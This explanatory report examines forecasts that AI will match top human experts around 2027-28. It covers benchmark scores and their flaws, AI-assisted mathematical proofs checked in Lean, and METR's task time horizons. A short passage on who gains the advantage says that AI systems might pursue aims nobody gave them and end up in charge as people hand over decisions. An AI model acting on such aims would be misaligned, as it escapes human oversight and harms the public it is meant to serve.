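# Could AI match top human experts within a year or two, and who would gain the advantage?

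## What the claim says and how it could be tested

In November 2026 Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, forecast that AI will match top human experts by about the end of 2027. He was speaking to Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Indulgexpress' *Will humans become permanently unemployable?* quotes his definition of this as AI "as good as or better than the best expert at almost every field". His examples were programming, filmmaking and politics. The Free Press Journal reports that this was his personal forecast, not Anthropic's. The date is imprecise. People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027* quotes him as giving both "something like 1.3 years" and "end of 2027", but 1.3 years from the month of publication is about March 2028.

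Lin's forecast is about what AI will be able to do. He expects a long delay before employers use that ability everywhere, partly because there are too few robots for physical work. When Palisade asked whether mass unemployment would arrive within 15 months, he said no, according to Infobae's *Un investigador de Anthropic advierte que casi todos los humanos van a* (2026). High employment in early 2028 would therefore not refute his forecast.

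Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the best-known earlier version of the claim in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, and repeated its definition of "powerful AI" in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He defines it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use everything available to a person working remotely, including the internet, video, a mouse and a keyboard, and does so more skilfully than the most capable humans. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work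 separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Unlike Lin's definition, which covers only how good the AI is, Amodei's includes how much of it there would be, which matters a good deal for who gains.

Amodei first said that powerful AI could arrive in 2026 at the earliest but might take "much longer", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* reported. Anthropic was firmer in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) argued that even if he was right about the technology, human failings, institutions and laws would slow progress more than he allowed.

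### How current models learn

Both forecasts concern generative AI, software that produces text, computer code, images or video after learning patterns from a very large number of examples. A text model is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, a company runs the network over an enormous body of mostly human writing and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next fragment of text. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not reliably correct. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Mathematics and programming suit this method well because a computer can check an answer or run the code. Reinforcement learning also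 made it worthwhile to let models reason for longer at run time, while they are working on a question. The model writes out intermediate steps, tries alternatives and drops the ones that fail, so extra computing on a single question can improve the answer without changing the parameters.

Amodei's optimism rests on the "scaling laws", a regularity that he and his co-founders were among the first to document. As developers add computing power and training tasks, he writes, models get predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". That claim covers only measurable skills, and a skill that a company can measure easily is usually one that it can also train by reinforcement learning. Judging which problem deserves five years of somebody's life, by contrast, has no score. A smooth rise in the measured skills is therefore good evidence about those skills but weaker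 evidence about the rest of an expert's work.

### Four meanings of expert level

"Expert level" can mean at least four things, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

The easiest way for AI to match experts is to beat them on tests with known answers, because somebody has already chosen the question, supplied the information and made sure a right answer exists. Finishing an expert's task alone, such as writing a working program or a legal brief over several days, is harder. The AI must notice its own mistakes and fill gaps in the instructions, though a grader can still judge the finished product. Doing an expert's whole job is harder still, because much of a job consists of finding out what needs doing, remembering months of context and dealing with other people, and nobody writes down most of this work as tasks. Doing every white-collar job is the hardest, since one persistent weakness,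 such as in reading images, could keep AI out of whole occupations even if it were strong elsewhere.

Results at one level do not carry over to the next. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (April 2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects while test scores were rising fast. That figure describes older models and may well be out of date. The wording of the question also changes people's answers by decades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation.

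A mathematician's work shows the difference between passing a test, completing an expert task and doing the whole job. Proving a precise statement is a test if the proof is already known. If nobody has a proof and the work takes weeks, it is an expert task, though it still has a clear finish because other mathematicians or a proof-checking program can verify each step. An AI that did this better than any human would be at expert level on single tasks, but it might still be unable to tell which statements are worth proving. Choosing a problem requires a sense of which questions are both within reach and likely to open up others, and it may take ten years to learn whether the choice was good. The head of a research group must also decide when a student should give up on an approach, whom to hire, what to promise a funder and which rival result to take seriously. No single output shows whether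 she does this well. A claim that AI matches the best mathematicians in the whole job therefore needs evidence about all of this work, and proofs supply only part of it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, uses "research taste" to mean the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from them. It has defined three milestones on the upper half of the scale, each with a test specific enough to debate.

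| Milestone | What the AI can do | The test | Computing power allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All the coding at a leading AI company | With every human coder gone, the company moves as fast as it would with human coders and no AI | 5% of the company's supply |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All AI research and development | The AI qualifies as an AC, and its research taste equals that of a staff in which every human researcher is as skilled as the best one | 1% of the company's supply for the research, besides the share for coding |
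| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US | Half of the country's AI computing power to cover any 10% of those jobs |

An AC does the whole job of one occupation as well as the people who now do it. An SAR does the whole job of an AI researcher as well as the best in the world. TED-AI corresponds to every white-collar job. Lin's forecast is at that level or slightly above it, since filmmaking and politics involve a lot of work that isn't done at a desk.

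The tests for AC and SAR compare the AI with humans who have no AI. A company with an SAR could therefore still do better by keeping its researchers to work alongside it, so the milestone does not by itself make people useless. The test for TED-AI is looser than its name suggests, because most remote jobs belong to ordinary professionals, and the 5% that the test leaves out could include the jobs where the best experts work. The wording has also changed. The 2025 definition was AI "at least as good as" top experts, while Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, write of AI that is better than top experts.

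The order of arrival is also uncertain. AI research is mostly done on computers, by companies with a strong incentive to automate it first, so an SAR could exist well before AI can do a tax lawyer's job. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects the gap to be short, because an SAR would build better AI that could soon do everything else. The AI Futures Project models the same step but acknowledges that its method for translating research ability into general ability is very rough.

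### What would count as true, and how probable it must be

Amodei's definition needs more work before anyone can check it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical analysis from November 2025, does some of that work by interpreting "powerful AI" as AI with three abilities: automating AI research and development almost completely; doing the remote part of scientific research at most companies in most relevant fields; and doing the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI is obviously capable of none of these at the start of July 2027, the analysis counts Anthropic's prediction as false. It also sets earlier milestones. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027 through steady progress, AI would have to do nearly all research engineering, the programming behind AI experiments, by December 2026.

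Outsiders may find even these tests hard to apply. Staff at an AI company would know whether it still needed its human researchers, but the public might not, particularly if the company kept its strongest model for internal use. Most of the forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Amodei has written that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. If companies or governments stopped the work in 2027, a missed date would be weak evidence against the forecast.

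A forecaster may claim that an outcome is plausible or that it is likely. An outcome is plausible if nothing known rules it out and its probability is high enough that a sensible person would plan for it. When the stakes are this large, 5 or 10% is enough. An outcome is likely only if its probability is above 50%. Evidence that trends could bring AI to expert level by 2028 supports the claim that this is plausible. To show that it is likely, a forecaster must also show that the combined probability of the ways the trends might fail is below 50%.

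Reports of the claim often blur how likely it is meant to be. Amodei wrote in January 2026 of a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years, but Fortune (2026) reported him as saying it "will arrive within the next two years". Anthropic's own wording has also varied between "we expect" and "could". Redwood Research takes "we expect" to mean more than 50% and "could" to mean perhaps more than 25%, and considers about 50% the fairest reading overall. Its own estimate was about 6%, which it still called high enough to be very concerning. A year later, the disagreement is closer to whether powerful AI is expected or only possible. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028, while Zvi Mowshowitz warns against treating a possibility as the baseline. A single miss would be weak evidence against a forecaster who said 50%, since even well-calibrated forecasts of 50%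 fail half the time.

### Whose advantage, and what kinds of evidence

Amodei illustrates the stakes by asking readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027. Much depends on who controls them. The company that trained the AI could use it to pull further ahead of other developers, and an AC or SAR would help that company before it helped or harmed anyone else. A state could gain an advantage over other states and its own citizens in weapons, cyber operations or intelligence. Firms that buy AI, and people who own shares, chips and data centres, could take income that now goes to wages. Workers could become more productive for a time or, as Lin expects, lose their bargaining power altogether. The wider public might get better medicine and cheaper services but have less say over how it is governed. AI systems could also gain the advantage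 themselves, because they might pursue aims that nobody gave them. In Lin's account, they could end up in charge as people hand over more and more decisions and understand less and less of what is going on.

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether any of this is close.

- Test scores show whether a model can answer hard questions under controlled conditions, where somebody has already done the work of posing them.
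- Measurements of task length show how long a piece of work AI can finish alone at a stated success rate, provided that the work is tidy enough to grade.
- Trials at real work show whether a client or employer would accept the result, though newer models soon overtake the ones in the trial.
- Data from inside AI companies show how far AI speeds up the work that matters most for further progress, but the companies largely decide what outsiders see.
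- Models of progress show what follows if certain trends and feedback effects continue, and their answers are only as good as the guesses that fill the gaps in the data.
- Forecasts show how informed people weigh all of this together, including considerations that nobody has managed to measure.

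## Test scores and unsolved mathematical problems

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished strong models from one another. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports FrontierMath scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

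It is less clear which humans to compare these scores with. Every FrontierMath problem has an author who can solve it, but few mathematicians could solve many problems outside their own speciality. Specialists also wrote the roughly 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, on subjects from classics to chemistry. On both tests, the natural comparison is with a different expert for each question. A model can therefore beat every individual on the whole test and still be weaker than the right specialist on many of the questions. Only a score close to 100% would rule this out, and only for the questions asked.

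The ARC-AGI tests, run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, compare AI with ordinary members of the public. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small game-like worlds without instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all of these worlds. The tests are meant to measure how well a model copes with something new. A perfect score would mean that it does this as well as ordinary people, but would not show expertise in any field.

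ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much a score can depend on the harness, the software around the model. The best model scored about 0.5% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models. The higher score still matters for forecasting expert work, since an employer would use whatever harness worked best, but it measures the model and its software together.

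### How to read a rising score

Todd admits that he misread low scores in early 2025. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, even though it adds only two percentage points.

Steady progress can look like a sudden leap when it is measured in percentages. The reason is easiest to see in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. At 2% a model solves one problem for every 49 it fails, and at 4% it solves one for every 24, so its odds have roughly doubled. Going from 10% to 20% slightly more than doubles the odds, from 1:9 to 1:4, while going from 10% to 12% raises them by less than a quarter. If a model started at 2% and each new version doubled the odds, the following scores would be about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and 72%. The percentages would barely change at first and then rise quickly, although the odds doubled every time. Near the top, the same steady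 progress looks like a slowdown, because going from 96% to 98% again roughly doubles the odds.

Fast-rising scores on one test are therefore weak evidence that progress is speeding up. A better measure has to cover many tests of different difficulty, which is the purpose of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch assumes that each AI model has a single level of capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, that describes how sharply scores on it rise with capability. If p is the share of questions that a model gets right, then

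log(p / (1 − p)) = a × (C − D).

Epoch then finds the values of C, D and a that together best fit all the recorded scores. Old and new models are rarely given the same tests, but overlapping chains of models and tests put them all on one scale.

Adding 15 ECI points to C multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts, rather than adding a fixed percentage. The factor differs between benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the recent pace at about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before April 2024. Models now gain in a year most of what they gained in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1. Todd notes that it was unclear in early 2025 whether this faster trend would last,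 but that it has so far.

However, no value on the scale corresponds to a human expert. Extending the line to 2028 gives a score, but it doesn't show what a model with that score could do. The index also reduces performance to a single number, so it can rise steadily while a weakness that might keep AI out of an occupation hardly changes.

### Leaked and faulty questions

Test scores mean less if the model's training data included the questions. Developers gather training text from much of the public internet, where test questions and their answers also circulate, so it is hard to be sure that none were included. Keeping a test private reduces this risk but does not remove it. In December 2024 Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to almost all of its questions. Epoch apologised for the lack of openness. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for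 how it used the problems, though access alone is not evidence that it trained on them.

The clearest case of both leaks and faults is SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model fixes real bugs in published software and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI audited it in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark. A good programmer could fail these problems with a correct solution, while a model that had seen the official fix might pass. OpenAI also found faulty questions when it audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. Epoch has since published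 reviews of many benchmarks, and Zvi Mowshowitz noted in late November that some common ones had severe problems.

Faulty questions can lower scores as well as inflate them. Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all problems when it revised FrontierMath in June 2026, but this probably explains little of the jump on Tier 4. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, a model that solved 5% of the set would have solved about 9% of the sound ones, so most of the rise to 97.6% would remain.

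### Open problems before November 2026

An open problem has no known answer, so an AI cannot have memorised it. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new mathematical insight, and he concedes that this made his forecasts far too cautious.

The early successes were modest. In December 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry without human help. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes how he labelled every paragraph of his paper as written by a human or by AI and linked to the prompts. Few later claims have been as open. By July 2026 AI was being used on more famous problems. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used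 Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when certain algebraic formulas can be reversed. Other people can check a counterexample by calculation without understanding how it was found.

In August Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to solve the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It failed but produced a new result about a related question. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the work for Anthropic, while Claude and another member of staff translated it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explained that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. That was a fair account of the result, but it was out of date about three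 months later.

In September, OpenAI claimed its AI agents had shown that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a smooth flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. In a breakdown, quantities such as the flow's speed become infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether this can happen, and its statement of the problem allows an answer that includes such a force. It offers the same sum for each of six other "Millennium" problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

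Mathematicians had already done much of the groundwork. Scientific American reported that the method came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians who had spent years constructing breakdowns of this forced kind. According to Willison, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working on related equations for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had their own breakthrough on 15 August. They published results for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, just before OpenAI's announcement. The AI therefore completed a promising approach that specialists already knew, apparently ahead of the people who were using it. Todd wrote on 24 October that nobody had formally validated the solution and that doing so could take several years.

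On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that the same unreleased model had written. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that those without one might contain errors. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, though he admits that he understood none of them. His check is useful evidence that the logic holds, but it does not show whether each proof settles the problem named in its title or whether that problem was worth settling.

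The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford had never expected to see a proof of it in his lifetime. He told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's proof used many ideas that people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. If he is right, the AI's advantage came partly from stamina and breadth, which may be enough for much of an expert's work.

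Such announcements leave out the failures. A company can try thousands of problems, use as much computing power as it likes and publish only the ones it solved. Epoch's trial on open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős gives a better idea of how often AI succeeds, because the number of attempts is known. With a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of 68. The best systems can solve some problems that mathematicians could not, but a given system with a given budget will fail at most of the open problems it tries.

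### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function begins as an infinite sum, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. Its zeros at the negative even numbers are well understood. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). A proof of Riemann's proposal would guarantee that such errors stay small however far one counts.

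Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no proof that a person could read. The code also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function.

The new proof started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since written a guide to the new proof. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the central idea is to construct highly divisible objects and then set their divisibility against a limit on their size. In the same way, a positive whole number divisible by 1,000 cannot be smaller than 1,000. If the primes were more irregular than Riemann proposed, the constructed objects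 would be too small for their divisibility, which is impossible. To make the contradiction strong enough, the proof uses a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Each one adds to the divisibility, but the accumulated error grows faster than the gain, so the chain must be neither too short nor too long. Its length is roughly the square root of the size of the sum over primes that has to be controlled.

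Accounts differ on who thought of the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with finding it and Claude with working out its length. According to Freedom Bunker, which quotes more of the note, Alpöge steered the work towards the right setting and Claude supplied the step that he expects to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Either way, Alpöge is a specialist who had been planning for this problem since he was a student, and he chose it and pointed the AI in a promising direction. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. In a footnote, he says he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

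The only evidence for this division of labour is an Anthropic employee's account, though the correctness of the proof does not depend on it. He published the day after the company's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and rejected the cynical explanation for it.

The shorter versions of the proof that appeared on 25 November are some further evidence of what Claude can do. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and also released a more readable version of about 300,000. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all the code and documentation while the human researchers gave direction and advice. Outside volunteers had tried to shorten the original by deleting unused passages but could remove only about 8%. Sernau and Claude restructured the argument, and some parts needed completely new reasoning.

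### What a Lean proof guarantees

A proof in Lean is computer code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this with the statistical way a language model works. The kernel rejects an invalid argument even if it is persuasive enough that it might fool a reader or another AI model. If the kernel accepts a proof and has no relevant bug, the theorem written in the file follows from the assumptions written there.

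Three things can still go wrong, and reviewers of the Riemann proof looked for each of them.

The kernel may have a bug, so programmers have written several versions in different languages. Two independent programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake. The joint statement by the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists several versions that accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The reviewers also ran the checks on an inert copy, so that no hidden code in the original files could interfere.

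The theorem may not be the famous problem, since a slightly altered definition could turn a hard statement into an easy one and Lean would still accept the proof. Here the wording came from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matches Mathlib's statement.

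The proof may also assume something that nobody has proved. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describes a log of checks published by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All 175,187 modules of the code passed, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Axiom Math later announced, on 29 November, an extension of the method to a wider family of functions. Root.cz reports that its code passes the checker but relies on three extra axioms that stand for theorems in the published literature. The result is conditional until somebody confirms that the axioms match those theorems.

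The two Lean groups declared "full confidence" in the Riemann proof on 21 November, one day after its release. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some additional checks were still running on 22 November, but the finished ones had found no errors. Rubinstein completed his checks of the compact version four days later, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* says the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president has said that the rules date from before AI and that it has not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. The institute's position is not a reason to doubt the theorem, and the proof is exceptionally well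 checked by the ordinary standards of evidence about AI.

Human review is also an imperfect alternative. Quanta Magazine describes another AI discovery, a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

Lean cannot provide an understanding of the proof. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". ITHome reports that only 6.6% of the original code is the final argument and that the rest builds the mathematics the argument needs, much of which had never been in Mathlib. In his note, Alpöge mentioned a written draft of more than 250,000 pages, and several news outlets repeated the number as fact, but he said three days later that he had been joking. More useful accounts have followed, including expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, though AI did much of the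 work on these and no independent person had fully reviewed them by the end of November.

### Problems without an automatic check

Until recently, formalizing a major proof in Lean took teams of volunteers to fill in the details (Computational Complexity, 2026). The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one case in which software engineers with a few spare hours at the weekend took on individual steps. Claude and Alpöge went from an early milestone to a complete formal proof in about six weeks. AI can now produce long arguments together with the means of checking them.

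Automatic checking makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning, and it also lets a model discard failed attempts while working on a problem. Software tests help with programming in a similar way, but the faults in SWE-bench show that they are a much weaker guarantee than a Lean kernel. Legal strategies and company plans can't be checked automatically. The fastest-rising scores therefore probably exaggerate how close AI is to matching experts in other fields.

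In the same late-November post that covered the Riemann proof, Mowshowitz remarked that AI systems "remain remarkably bad" at writing. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had repeatedly tried to get models to write good detective fiction and found it very hard. But the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thought that Google's new model, Gemini Neon, was great at writing. Informed people can disagree about the quality of writing in a way that they cannot about a Lean proof, which also makes it difficult for developers to train a model to write better novels.

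The mathematician Kit Yates goes further than most in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), where he expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. The case that it has is now strong for the single task of proving a precisely stated theorem, because a person and an AI together did what nobody had managed in 167 years, and the person says he could not keep up. The case is weaker for the whole job of a mathematician, because a human picked the target, and everyone already knew it was important.

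Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wants his profession to give less credit for proving something first and more for what he calls proof digestion. This covers explaining and reviewing a result and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him. Tao's proposal would shift people towards work that Lean cannot check, but AI is already doing some of that work too. Rubinstein wrote his 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide still has gaps where nobody has yet put the machine's reasoning into a form mathematicians can readily follow.

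## How long a task AI can complete alone

Alpöge steered Claude towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, tries to measure how much a model can do when nobody steers it. It uses the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, which may be much longer than the model takes.

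### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes the first version of the test, which had 170 tasks in software engineering and research. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest about 16 hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics processor. According to the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid the testers for speed or success, stopped them after eight hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. One very slow tester affects a geometric mean less than an ordinary average.

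Each model then attempts the same tasks alone, in a harness that lets it write and run code. It gets about eight attempts at each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and a program scores the results. METR then fits a logistic curve to them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t).

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, and p is the probability that the model succeeds at it. METR finds the values of h and b that best fit the model's record. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b describes how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with human time as the measure of difficulty.

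The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives a model an 80% chance of success. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists both horizons. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, the curve would imply that the model succeeds at about 91% of tasks that take a person an hour and about 12% of tasks that take a person a month.

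The same curve would put the model's 99% horizon at about four minutes. That number would matter to an employer who wanted to stop checking the model's work, but METR's tasks cannot establish it. Measuring 99% reliability would take hundreds of varied tasks of each length, and if even 2% of them were faulty, no model could reach 99% without cheating.

### From minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. In March it corrected its analysis, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table shows which values predate the correction. The later values for Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 come from METR's data file as of October, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

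| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | METR's March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | — | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | — | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | — | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (5.3 before the correction) | 49 minutes | After |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | After |
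| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 3.1 hours | After |

The measured speed of this growth depends on the starting date. In METR's January data, the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. At the first rate, the horizon becomes 3.6 times as long in a year, and at the second, 17 times as long. Later estimates fall in between. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon becomes eight times as long in a year.

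The 50% and 80% horizons don't always rise together. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon grew by 6%. Readers discussing the online essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) suspected that noise had inflated the 50% figure, and one thought the 80% trend had returned to an older, slower pace. In the next result, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 2.7 times that of Opus 4.6, which is evidence against a lasting slowdown.

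METR published new results for public models on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was about 3.6 months. If a working week is Astra's 50% horizon, that horizon is about 40 hours. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Todd had used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models.

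Forecasters had expected shorter horizons. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, she already considered her forecasts for software much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Astra seems to be near the top of her range, though the comparison is rough because the new test has different tasks.

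### When AI might complete a month's work

A person who works full-time does about 167 hours a month. If growth is steady, the time until a model's horizon reaches that length is

doubling time × log₂(167 / present horizon).

Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours has to double 3.4 times, and its 80% horizon of 3.1 hours has to double 5.75 times. Counting from the evaluation in March 2026 gives these dates.

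| Success rate | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 10 months: January 2027 | About 13.5 months: spring 2027 | About 22 months: January 2028 |
| 80% | About 17 months: August 2027 | About 23 months: February 2028 | About 37 months: April 2029 |

At a 50% success rate, even the slowest trend reaches the target task length within a few weeks of the end of 2027. At 80%, only the fastest trend reaches it by the end of 2027. The middle one does so early in 2028, and the slowest after 2028. Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours instead of 3.1, but this brings the dates forward by only one to three months.

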